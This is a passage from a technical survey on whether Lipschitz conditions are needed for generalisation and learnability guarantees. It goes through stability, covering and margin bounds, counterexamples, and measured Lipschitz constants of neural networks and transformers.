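The exponent of L is now 2/(βc + 1), which is less than 2. For β = c = 1 and T = n = 10,000, the bound is 0.028 · L, so it rises only to 0.28 at L = 10. The lower exponent depends on the loss being bounded. For a steep loss, the proof uses a later t₀ and so relies more on the fact that losses cannot differ by more than 1.

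Zhang and colleagues later improved the dependence on T and n. They bound the stability constant by 2L²T^a/n^(1+a), again quadratic in L, when the step size is a/(βt), training runs for more than n steps, and examples are visited in random order without replacement. Their lower bound matches this in T and n when a is below 0.1.

Both results require the step size to shrink, but practitioners often keep it constant. Zhang and colleagues found a smooth non-convex loss for which the stability constant grows exponentially with T when the step size is constant. Smoothness alone therefore cannot give a useful bound for long training runs with a constant step size.

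### How L enters each bound

The last two columns of this table use the examples above with 10,000 training examples, and omit the small terms that depend on δ. The third row omits a constant factor.

| Proof | What is L-Lipschitz | Bound on the gap | L = 1 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction, linear model with B = R = 1 | loss in the prediction | 2LBR/√n | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Covering 100 parameters with B = 1 | loss in the parameters | order √(d log(LBn)/n) | 0.19 | 0.22 |
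| Covering all Lipschitz functions of 10 inputs | model in its input | order L · n^(−1/d) | 0.4 | 4 |
| Stability, convex loss, one pass with step size 0.01 | loss in the parameters | (2L²/n) Σ α_t | 0.02 | 2 |

The dependence on L is linear in the contraction argument, logarithmic in the covering argument for a ball of parameters, and quadratic in the stability argument for convex losses. For the class of all Lipschitz functions, the gap is linear in L, but the log covering number and the number of examples needed for a given gap grow like L^d.

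These differences come from the distance over which each proof applies the condition. In the parameter covering, that distance is η, which can be made arbitrarily small by adding points to the cover, and the bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of points. A steep loss therefore adds little to the bound, but every parameter adds to it. In the stability proof, the distance is between two parameter vectors and depends on the training run. A steep loss increases both that distance and its effect on the loss. The contraction inequality must hold for any two predictions that the class can make on the same example, however far apart, so the steepest slope of the loss multiplies the whole complexity term.

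## Is the assumption necessary or only convenient?

All the proofs above use a Lipschitz condition, but a different proof might not need one. The condition is necessary only if no algorithm can succeed when it does not hold.

The excess loss, F(w) − min F, is the difference between the population loss of the learned parameters and the lowest population loss in the class. A problem is learnable if, for every tolerance ε, the same number of examples is enough to bring the excess loss below ε with high probability under every data distribution.

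### Least squares with a single weight

Even linear regression with one weight is not learnable in this sense, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show. The prediction is wx, the loss is (wx − y)², and w can be any real number. Fix a sample size n and set

μ = log(100/99)/(2n).

The data come from one of two distributions:

- D₁ produces the example (x, y) = (1, 0) with probability μ and (μ, −1) otherwise.
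- D₂ always produces (μ, −1).

Under D₁, a training set consists entirely of copies of (μ, −1) with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ, which is at least e^(−2μn) = 0.99. Given such a training set, a deterministic algorithm returns the same weight ŵ whichever distribution produced it.

If ŵ is below −1/(2μ), the algorithm fails on D₁, because the rare example alone contributes μŵ² > 1/(4μ) to the population loss, while the weight 0 has a loss of only 1 − μ. If ŵ is −1/(2μ) or more, the algorithm fails on D₂, because its loss there is at least 1/4, while the weight −1/μ has a loss of zero. A slightly longer argument covers randomised algorithms.

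For n = 1,000, μ is about 0.000005. Least squares fits the typical training set perfectly, with a weight of −1/μ, or about −199,000. On D₁, this weight has a population loss of about 199,000, because one example in 199,000 has a loss of about 40 billion. At least 99% of training sets from D₁ don't contain this rare example. Any algorithm that returns a weight at least halfway from 0 to the least squares solution has an excess loss on D₁ of nearly 50,000 or more. An algorithm can avoid this by always returning 0, but then its excess loss on D₂ is 1.

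A million examples from D₁ would almost certainly include the rare one, and least squares would then return a single-digit weight with an excess loss near zero. But with a smaller μ, least squares would fail in the same way even on a million examples, so no sample size works for every distribution.

The inputs and targets in this example all lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is convex and 2-smooth in w. The loss is not Lipschitz in w, however, because w can take any value and the slope of the loss has no upper limit over that range.

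Restricting w to the interval from −1 to 1 doesn't help if the inputs are unbounded. Let D₁ now produce (1/μ, 0) with probability μ and (1, −1) otherwise, and let D₂ always produce (1, −1). If ŵ is below −1/2, the loss on D₁ is at least ŵ²/μ, which again exceeds 1/(4μ). If ŵ is −1/2 or more, the loss on D₂ is at least 1/4, while the weight −1 has zero loss.

This is the earlier example with every input divided by μ and every weight multiplied by μ. For a fixed μ, the loss is now Lipschitz in w, because w is bounded. But the constant is 2/μ², which is about 79 billion for n = 1,000 and grows with the square of n, so no single constant covers all the distributions in the argument.

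### Two conditions that restore learnability

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that two families of problems are learnable. In both, the loss is convex in w, and w ranges over a convex set in which ‖w‖ is at most B. Convex-Lipschitz-bounded problems also require the loss to be L-Lipschitz in w, while convex-smooth-bounded problems require it to be non-negative and β-smooth instead.

The algorithm in both proofs minimises F_S(w) + λ‖w‖² for some λ > 0. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards in every direction, which limits how far one example can move the minimiser. Let w be the minimiser for the training set S, and let w′ be the minimiser after z′ replaces the example zᵢ. Then

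λ‖w′ − w‖² ≤ [f(w′; zᵢ) − f(w; zᵢ)]/n + [f(w; z′) − f(w′; z′)]/n.

For an L-Lipschitz loss, the right-hand side is at most 2L‖w′ − w‖/n, so the minimiser moves by at most 2L/(λn). As in the stability proof for gradient descent, the loss changes by at most L times this distance, which bounds the expected generalisation gap by 2L²/(λn).

A large λ therefore keeps the gap small, but it also makes the algorithm fit the training data less closely. This costs at most λB². Setting λ = (L/B)√(2/n) balances the two costs and gives

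expected population loss ≤ min F + LB√(8/n).

Reaching an expected excess loss of ε therefore takes at most 8L²B²/ε² examples. With L = B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 800.

For smooth losses, the self-bounding property can replace the Lipschitz condition. It limits the expected generalisation gap to a constant times β/(λn) times the expected training loss. If the loss at w = 0 is at most 1, then 150βB²/ε² examples are enough. This number does not depend on the dimension of w.

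Losses in the smooth family are still Lipschitz on the ball. If the loss at w = 0 is at most 1, the self-bounding property limits the gradient there to √(2β). Smoothness lets the gradient grow by at most βB within the ball, so the Lipschitz constant is √(2β) + βB. However, using this constant in the Lipschitz theorem would overstate the number of examples needed. With β = 2 and B = 10, the constant is 22 and the theorem requires about 387,000/ε² examples, whereas the theorem for smooth losses requires 30,000/ε².

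### How much of the condition is necessary

For convex losses on a bounded set of parameters, learning is possible for every distribution if and only if the losses are uniformly Lipschitz on each compact subset of the set's relative interior. This means that on any closed region that stays away from the set's edge, one Lipschitz constant must work for all examples. Areces and Duchi proved this in 2025, as *Finding a stationary point of a stochastic convex problem* (Areces, Duchi and Sommers, 2026) reports.

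The regression example with unbounded inputs violates this condition. The example with unbounded weights satisfies it, since the loss is uniformly Lipschitz on every bounded interval, but the parameter set in that example is unbounded.

The condition is weaker than the usual assumption because the Lipschitz constant may grow without limit towards the edge of the domain. Take the losses 1 − √w and 1 − √(1 − w) for w between 0 and 1. Both are convex, but each becomes infinitely steep at one end of the interval, so neither is Lipschitz on the whole interval. Between 0.01 and 0.99, their slopes never exceed 5 in absolute value. A problem with these two losses is learnable.

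Every convex loss with values between 0 and M meets the condition. If the slope at a distance r from the edge of the domain were greater than M/r, convexity would force the loss above M before the edge. A bound on the values of a convex loss can therefore replace an explicit bound on its slope.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for all distributions at once. If an assumption excludes distributions with very rare examples that incur very large losses, learning may be possible even for loss functions that don't satisfy the condition.

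### The sample size for squared loss

Even where a Lipschitz constant exists, it can be a poor guide to the number of examples. Shamir (2014), in *The Sample Complexity of Learning Linear Predictors with the Squared Loss*, considers inputs with ‖x‖ ≤ 1, targets with |y| ≤ Y and linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ B, where B is at least 2Y. For any algorithm that returns a linear predictor, some distribution makes the expected excess loss at least a constant times the smallest of

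Y², (B² + dY²)/n and BY/√n.

Always predicting zero achieves Y². Mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent, achieves BY/√n up to a constant wherever this is below Y². Some online learning algorithms match or beat the middle term, but they return nonlinear predictors. Shamir conjectured that least squares over the bounded weights would match the lower bound, but Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy disproved this in 2020.

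If the weights are unbounded, the smallest term is Y² for every n, so no algorithm can guarantee more than a constant-factor improvement on predicting zero, even in one dimension. One of Shamir's constructions resembles the regression example above. When n is at most B²/Y², its input is usually only Y/B, but is 1 with probability 1/(3n).

Many results in statistics give a rate of dY²/n, with no dependence on B. They typically assume that the targets are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, or restrict the distribution of the inputs. Shamir's bound shows that the rate can depend on B when these assumptions are dropped.

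On this bounded set, the squared loss has Lipschitz constant 2(B + Y) in the parameters, so the Lipschitz theorem bounds the excess loss by 2(B + Y)B√(8/n), which grows with B² instead of BY. With B = 100, Y = 1 and a million examples, this bound is 57, whereas the rate BY/√n is 0.1 and predicting zero has an excess loss of at most 1. Replacing the separate bounds on the weights and targets with a single Lipschitz constant therefore loses information.

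### What the condition does not guarantee

A Lipschitz condition limits how much the loss changes with w, but not how large it is. *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with losses that don't depend on w. Suppose the loss is 1,000,000 on one example in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, for every w. This loss has a Lipschitz constant of 0. About 90% of training sets with 1,000 examples contain no high-loss examples and have a training loss of 0, but the population loss is 100. Every w is equally good, so the excess loss is zero even though the generalisation gap is large.

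Uniform convergence can fail for bounded losses too. An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book contains the following case. Let w lie in the unit ball in d dimensions and let the loss be

f(w; α) = Σⱼ αⱼwⱼ²,

where a fair coin decides whether each αⱼ is 0 or 1. This loss is convex, lies between 0 and 1 and has a slope of at most 2. A given coordinate is switched off in all n examples with probability 2^(−n). If d = 2ⁿ, the chance that this happens to at least one coordinate is about 63%. The vector with a 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere then has a training loss of 0 and a population loss of 1/2. For 20 examples, this takes about a million dimensions.

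The contraction inequality applies to losses that depend on w through a single prediction. Here the loss depends on each coordinate separately, so the inequality does not prevent this failure. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) draws the same distinction between bounded linear problems, which have uniform convergence, and some convex Lipschitz problems, which lack it even locally but are still learnable. In the coin example, minimising the training loss plus λ‖w‖² returns w = 0, which is optimal.

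In 2009, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan constructed a problem whose only empirical minimiser generalises badly, so the failure does not depend on an unlucky choice among several minimisers. In the coin example, w = 0 also minimises the training loss without the penalty, but adding a term such as 0.01 · Σⱼ 2^(−j)(1 − wⱼ)² leaves only a bad minimiser, because the term pulls the switched-off coordinate towards 1 and no training example pulls it back. The pull on coordinate j is only of order 2^(−j), however, so an algorithm that stops very slightly short of the minimum can avoid the bad solution. The number of dimensions is also exponential in n.

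Feldman showed in 2016 that some empirical minimisers can fail when the dimension d is proportional to the number of examples n, and asked whether all of them can. Burla and Livni (2026) proved in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that all of them can. They constructed a convex, 1-Lipschitz problem with d = 6n. With probability at least 1/2, every solution whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has an excess population loss above a fixed constant. For 10,000 examples, n^(−3/2) is one millionth.

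Regularised minimisation and stochastic gradient descent still achieve an excess loss of order 1/√n on this problem because they minimise the training loss less precisely. With 10,000 examples, the regularisation penalty may leave the training loss about 0.01 above its minimum. Burla and Livni note that their worst-case result doesn't imply such a failure on every convex problem.

Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, determined how many examples are needed for every empirical risk minimiser to perform well on the population. The table gives sample sizes for 1-Lipschitz losses on the unit ball, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The last row comes from Cheng and colleagues.

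| Guarantee | Examples needed | d = 10,000, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex loss, best algorithms | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Convex loss, every empirical minimiser | d/ε + 1/ε² | 1 million |
| Convex loss, uniform convergence | d/ε² | 100 million |
| Non-convex loss, any algorithm | d/ε² | 100 million |

*Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) describes the worst case for empirical minimisers as now understood, and distinguishes its dependence on dimension from that of uniform convergence. Convexity reduces this dependence from d/ε² for uniform convergence to d/ε for empirical minimisers. A convex loss never falls below its tangent at the best parameters w*. If w* lies inside the ball, the average height of the loss at w above this tangent equals the excess loss of w.

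These heights are non-negative and bounded. If their mean is at least 2ε, the probability that their average over the training set falls below ε shrinks exponentially in εn. Carmon and colleagues compare this to distinguishing between two coins. It takes about 1/ε flips to tell a coin that lands heads with probability ε from one with probability 2ε, but about 1/ε² flips if the probabilities are 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε. A covering of the ball contains about (1/ε)^d points, which introduces the factor d. The tangent's slope also has to be estimated from the data, which takes only about 1/ε² examples in any dimension.

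The last row matters for neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the parameters. Cheng and colleagues prove that for general Lipschitz losses on a Euclidean ball, no algorithm improves on the d/ε² rate in the worst case, and that minimising the training loss achieves it. The dimension-free rate for convex problems therefore depends on convexity as well as the Lipschitz condition.

A Lipschitz condition also does not make the training and population gradients agree. Areces and colleagues construct convex, 1-Lipschitz losses with infinitely many possible directions of steepest slope. Each example omits each direction independently with probability δ, so however large the training set is, some direction is missing from every example in it. Moving far enough in that direction leads to an empirical minimiser where the training gradient is zero but the population gradient has norm 1 − δ.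 This matters for tasks such as building prediction intervals, where a small population gradient, unlike a small excess loss, guarantees that the interval contains the true outcome often enough.

### Why the assumption is so common

Despite these limits, the assumption remains standard. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) states that existing bounds commonly assume a bounded loss or a known global Lipschitz constant. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) still gives separate results for Lipschitz losses and for non-negative smooth losses, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David did in 2014.

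The Lipschitz condition is appealing partly because it is easy to check, since Lipschitz constants multiply under composition. If the natural loss isn't Lipschitz, an author can often modify it. For example, *Contextual Learning for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses a capped squared loss, bounds its gradient and then applies the theorem for convex Lipschitz losses.

The condition also holds for the usual training losses for classification, so one proof applies to all of them. Balcan and colleagues present this as an advantage of their bounds for tuning regularisation. Earlier analyses relied on the explicit structure of squared loss, while their analysis requires only that the loss be bounded and Lipschitz.

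For convex problems and linear predictors, the resulting bounds can also be independent of the dimension, so they remain useful for models with more parameters than training examples.

Optimisation theory uses the same constant. On a bounded set of diameter D, stochastic gradient methods for convex L-Lipschitz losses reach an expected excess loss of order LD/√k after k steps, which is the best possible rate in the worst case. If each step uses a new example, this bounds the excess population loss directly, so no separate generalisation proof is needed.

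Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the distribution of an algorithm's output, needs a similar bound. If every gradient has norm at most L, replacing one example in a batch of b changes the average gradient by at most 2L/b. Private versions of gradient descent add random noise proportional to this bound. When no such L is available, they can clip each example's gradient to a chosen maximum norm, which provides a bound without any assumption about the loss.

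## How large are the Lipschitz constants of trained neural networks?

The Lipschitz constants in these proofs are easy to calculate for a linear model, but nobody knows how to efficiently compute a deep network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input. Theorems therefore use an upper bound, usually the product of the layers' spectral norms (the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector). For large networks, this product can exceed the slopes measured near the data by dozens of orders of magnitude.

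### The spectral-norm margin bound

The best-known theorem that uses this product comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. It covers networks that alternate weight matrices A₁, …, A_k with fixed activation functions. The theorem measures the size of such a network by its spectral complexity,

C = (ρ₁s₁ · ρ₂s₂ ⋯ ρ_k s_k) · (Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2).

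- sᵢ is the spectral norm of Aᵢ.
- ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the i-th activation function. It is 1 for the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
- bᵢ is the distance of Aᵢ from a reference matrix chosen before training, measured by adding up the Euclidean lengths of the rows of the difference. The reference can be zero. For residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix.

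The first bracket is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant in its input, and the second is a correction factor. With several classes, the margin of an example is the score of its correct class minus the highest other score. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

error rate on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + a term of order r·C·ln(W)/(γ√n) + a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n),

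where r is the root mean square length of the training inputs and W is the largest layer width, counting the input as a layer. The order notation hides constants and further logarithms. This has the same form as the margin bound for linear classifiers, with C in place of the limit on the weight vector's norm.

The proof covers the network one layer at a time. It replaces each weight matrix with one from a finite list, which changes that layer's output slightly. Every later layer j can enlarge this error by a factor of up to ρⱼsⱼ, so the product of the spectral norms appears in the bound on the covering number. The proof then uses this to bound the Rademacher complexity and applies the ramp loss.

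If ten ReLU layers each have a spectral norm of 2, the product of the norms is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With norms of 1.1 it would be about 2.6, and with fifty layers of norm 2 it would be about 10¹⁵.

The correction factor matters too. Suppose each matrix is twice an orthogonal matrix of width 100 and the references are zero. Every row then has length 2, so bᵢ = 200 and bᵢ/sᵢ = 100. The second bracket is 10^(3/2) · 100, or about 3,160, and C is about 3.2 million. With 10,000 inputs of length 1, the main term is about 149,000/γ. This network's outputs have length at most 1,024, so no margin exceeds √2 · 1,024, or about 1,450. Even at that margin the term is about 100, and reducing it to 1 would take more than 100 million inputs.

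The factor of 1,024 cancels in the last calculation because the largest possible margin is proportional to it. More generally, doubling the weights of one layer in a ReLU network without bias terms doubles both the product and every margin, so C/γ doesn't change if the references are zero. A large product therefore makes the bound too loose to be useful only when the network stretches its data far less than the product allows.

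### Why the product overestimates the constant

The product of the layers' spectral norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant only if every layer stretches the same signal as much as it can. In a network of two layers with a ReLU between them, for example, the first layer might multiply one coordinate by 2 and the other by 0.1, and the second might do the reverse. The product is then 4, but the two layers together multiply each coordinate by at most 0.2, so the network's constant is 0.2. Five such pairs in a row give a product of 1,024 and a constant of 0.00032.

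The activation function can also make the product of spectral norms a looser bound. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the product is valid for any activation with Lipschitz constant 1 and ignores that the slope of a ReLU is never negative. For example, suppose a network maps a number x to the pair (x, −x), applies the activation to each entry and adds the results. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product is 2. If the activation is the absolute value, the output is 2|x|, so the Lipschitz constant is exactly 2. With a ReLU, the output is |x|, so the constant is 1.

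Better upper bounds exist. LipSDP, a method based on semidefinite programming (optimisation over matrices), uses the limits on the activation's slope and gives the exact answer of 1 in this example, but it is too slow for very large networks. ECLipsE-Fast replaces the optimisation with a recursive formula and gives √2 here. Syed and Hu generalise that formula with an adjustable number c between 0 and 2, where c = 1 gives ECLipsE-Fast. Their bound in this example is √(2/c), which approaches 1 as c approaches 2. For deeper networks, the best c in one layer depends on the other layers, and there is no known rule for choosing it in advance.

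Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that finding the exact constant is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all networks unless P = NP. In a ReLU network, for example, each hidden unit is either on or off, and the network is linear wherever the pattern of on and off units stays the same. The constant is the largest spectral norm among these linear pieces. With only 100 hidden units there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns, and the algorithm also has to determine which of them occur for some input.

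### Slopes measured near the data

A lower bound is much easier to obtain. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's output with respect to its input, and its spectral norm at a given input is the network's slope there. The largest slope at training points is therefore a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, by Khromov and Singh, compares this bound with the product of the layers' norms.

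For the image classifier ResNet50 on the ImageNet data set, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already about 10²⁷ before training. Most of the discrepancy remains in theorems that divide this product by the margin, because a network can give an input a large margin only if it is steep between the origin and that input.

The true constant could lie anywhere between the two bounds, so Khromov and Singh looked for steeper points. In one test, the problem had two input coordinates and three classes, so they could evaluate the slope at a million points spread over the whole input square. The largest slope they found was 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 from the training points and an upper bound of 389 from the product. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay close to these boundaries.

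The input space of ImageNet is too large for such a search. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes and evaluated a million mixtures of them. The slopes rose by less than a factor of 2. In tests on smaller data sets, images altered to fool the network and data from outside the training distribution also raised the estimate only slightly.

These searches are good evidence about the neighbourhood of the data but weaker evidence about regions far from any image, which also matter for a theorem that uses the global constant. Even the lower bound takes a lot of compute for large networks. Computing it on all of ImageNet would require about 1.2 million Jacobians, each with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and almost as much compute as training the network, so Khromov and Singh used 200,000 images for ResNet50.

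Training made networks steeper in these experiments. In a fully connected network with hidden layers of width 256, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rose 63-fold during training and the upper bound 66-fold. At width 65,536, the lower bound rose 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the differences between the scores grow, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. This could explain the increase, but the slopes also grew with squared loss. An estimate of the constant at initialisation is therefore a poor guide to its value after training.

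### Self-attention has no global constant

Standard transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no finite upper bound on their Lipschitz constant. This is because of self-attention, which lets each position in a text draw on the others by replacing its vector with a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. The weights come from a softmax over inner products, so a larger inner product gives a larger weight.

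Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this function is not Lipschitz. Their argument is clearest when each position holds a single number. The i-th output is then

Σⱼ pᵢⱼxⱼ, with pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(a·xᵢxⱼ),

where the weights of the network determine a. Suppose that xᵢ = 0. All inner products with xᵢ are then zero, so each of the N positions gets the weight 1/N. If xᵢ increases slightly, the weights shift towards the larger numbers when a is positive. The output changes at the rate

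a · (variance of x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N,

and the variance has no upper limit. For the three numbers 0, 10 and −10 with a = 1, this slope at the first position is 67. For 0, 100 and −100 it is about 6,667.

On a closed and bounded set of inputs, self-attention has a Lipschitz constant that depends on the size of the set. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved that on any such set, the constant is at most a fixed factor times √n for sequences of length n, and that this rate is tight for reasonable lengths. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) would raise the bound tenfold. For much longer sequences, they proved a bound that does not depend on n. Their experiments on the language models BERT and GPT-2 supported these results.

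Changing the formula for self-attention can also make it Lipschitz. Kim and colleagues replaced the inner product with the negative squared distance between two transformed vectors. This version is Lipschitz on the whole space if both vectors go through the same transformation. In the Euclidean norm, their bound on its constant grows roughly like √N log N, where N is the sequence length.

### Transformers trained with an enforced bound

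Existing transformers lack a finite Lipschitz constant, so Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers that have one in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step, rescaled the inner products in self-attention and removed layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. They also replaced the ordinary residual connection, x + block(x), with a weighted average of x and block(x), because the ordinary connection can double the Lipschitz bound at every layer even if each block has a constant of 1.

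The largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text. The bounds in the table hold for a norm equal to the largest root mean square size among the token vectors, so they are not directly comparable with Euclidean constants.

| Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
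| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| none (baseline) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Newhouse and colleagues trained a model with a Lipschitz bound of 10, and it predicted about half as many tokens correctly as the baseline. To match the baseline, they had to loosen the cap on the weights until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴ and train on four times as many tokens.

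10²⁶⁴ is a guaranteed upper bound, and the actual constant may be far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation inside this model was only 160, which Newhouse and colleagues take as a sign that it operates far from the worst case. The experiment therefore shows that the bound this method guarantees can be very large for an accurate language model, but not that such models must have large Lipschitz constants.

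Accuracy alone does not require a large Lipschitz constant. Dividing all the final scores by 10²⁶³ would reduce the bound to 10 without changing any predicted token, though it would also divide every margin by the same factor. Newhouse and colleagues mention this kind of rescaling but did not use it.

Small models can perform well under tight Lipschitz bounds. On the CIFAR-10 image data set, a network with a bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with a bound of 7,619, and it withstood larger adversarial changes to the images. A small transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

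### From input slopes to parameter slopes

All these numbers concern the slope of the model in its input, whereas the stability proof for stochastic gradient descent needs the slope of the loss in the parameters. The two are related. As Newhouse and colleagues explain, a change to the weights of an early layer has to pass through the later layers, so its effect depends on how steep those layers are in their own inputs. In a ReLU network without bias terms, changing one weight matrix by Δ changes the output by at most

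‖Δ‖ · ‖x‖ · (product of the other layers' spectral norms).

In the ten-layer example, this is 512 · ‖x‖ · ‖Δ‖. For an input of length 28, as in the earlier image example, the bound on the slope with respect to one layer's weights is about 14,300, compared with 1,024 for the slope with respect to the input. Substituting either number for L would make the quadratic stability bound vacuous by a wide margin. The loss could still change slowly where the model's output changes quickly.

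### Do the bounds rank networks correctly?

A bound that is far too large could still be useful if it were smaller for networks that generalise better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three settings for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. This gave 2,187 combinations. They stopped training each network at a cross-entropy of 0.01, so that differences in training loss could not explain differences in the generalisation gap.

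They then used Kendall's τ to compare each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by actual gap. τ is the share of pairs of networks that the measure orders correctly minus the share that it orders wrongly. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and −1 for a perfectly reversed order. A second score, Ψ, compares networks that differ in only one of the seven choices and averages the results. This makes it harder for a measure to score well by detecting one influential choice.

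| Measure | τ over all pairs | Ψ | τ when only depth varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |

The path norm combines the products of squared weights along all paths from input to output. Sharpness is high if a small change to the weights can raise the training error to 10%.

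The spectral-norm bound ordered about 77% of all pairs wrongly, and about 95% of the pairs that differed only in depth. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this experiment, but each extra layer adds a factor to the product of spectral norms. The correlation was also negative for each of the other six choices, so depth is not the whole explanation. Setting the reference matrices to zero improved the scores but left them negative.

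This result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the gap stays below the bound. But it removes one reason for accepting a vacuous bound, the hope that we could at least learn from it what makes networks generalise.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) applied a stricter test to 24 measures, judging each by the experimental settings in which it did worst rather than by its average over all comparisons. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. The path norm and sharpness therefore aren't dependable replacements either, despite their better averages.

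More recently, Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, retested such measures by making small changes in training that leave the test error almost the same. For a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a data set of clothing images, they switched the optimiser from stochastic gradient descent with momentum to Adam. At small sample sizes, the path norm fell from about 10⁵ to about 0.1. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought it back to 10⁵ or more.

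One of Zhang and Louis's measures was the distance of the weights from initialisation in spectral norm, though they didn't plot the 2017 bound. After the network had fitted all its training data, this distance kept rising under Adam and fell slightly under gradient descent with momentum, while the test error remained similar.

Many networks contain normalisation layers that cancel any overall change in the scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis also proved that, for a fully scale-invariant network, two training schedules can produce weights that differ by a factor of α^(−t) after t steps, for some α below 1, while the network computes the same function at every step. With α = 0.9995, one set of weights is about 22,000 times as large as the other after 20,000 steps. Any measure based on the raw size of the weights therefore differs between the two runs, even though they produce the same function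 and so have the same true Lipschitz constant.

Zhang and Louis accept the objection that a good measure should depend on the optimiser, because different optimisers can lead to different functions. They criticise only measures that change greatly while the predictions and the test error hardly change.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found generalisation bounds that rise with the amount of training data. A bound that explains generalisation should fall, because more data normally reduces the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, with a batch size of 1. They stopped training once 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10.

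As the number of training examples, m, increased, the test error fell like m^(−0.43). The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, and the distance from the initial weights grew at least like m^0.4. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues therefore grew at least like m^0.68, despite the √m in their denominators. Ten times as much data reduced the test error by a factor of 2.7 but increased the bounds by a factor of at least about 4.8. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so they do not always grow this way.

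Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether better norms could solve the problem, and constructed cases in which no form of two-sided uniform convergence, which requires training and population loss to be close in both directions, can. In their linear example, each input consists of a signal and Gaussian noise. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise has D dimensions, with D much larger than m, and its expected squared length is 32.

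Starting from zero, the algorithm takes one gradient step that adds up y times the input over all training examples. The score it gives to an input then has two parts:

- The signal contributes 4y on every example.
- On a training example, the noise contributes about 32y, because the weights contain a copy of that example's own noise.
- On a new example, the noise contributes a random number with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D). For D = 4,000m, this is about 0.5, too small to outweigh the signal.

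The classifier is therefore almost always right on new data. Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the training set changes the scores to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every example wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this altered training set is exactly as likely as the original.

Uniform convergence requires one bound to hold, on nearly all training sets, for every classifier the algorithm may return. The bound must therefore cover this classifier on the altered set, where its error is 1 even though its population error is nearly 0. As a result, the bound is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small upper limit on the actual gap between population and training error, even when only classifiers the algorithm would return are considered.

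The margin bound for linear classifiers fails in the same way. The learned weights have a norm of about 6√m, the inputs have a length of about 5.7 and the training margins are about 36. The main term of the bound is twice the norm times the input length, divided by the product of the margin and √m. It is about 1.9 for every m, because the norm, which is the classifier's slope, grows in proportion to √m and cancels the benefit of more data.

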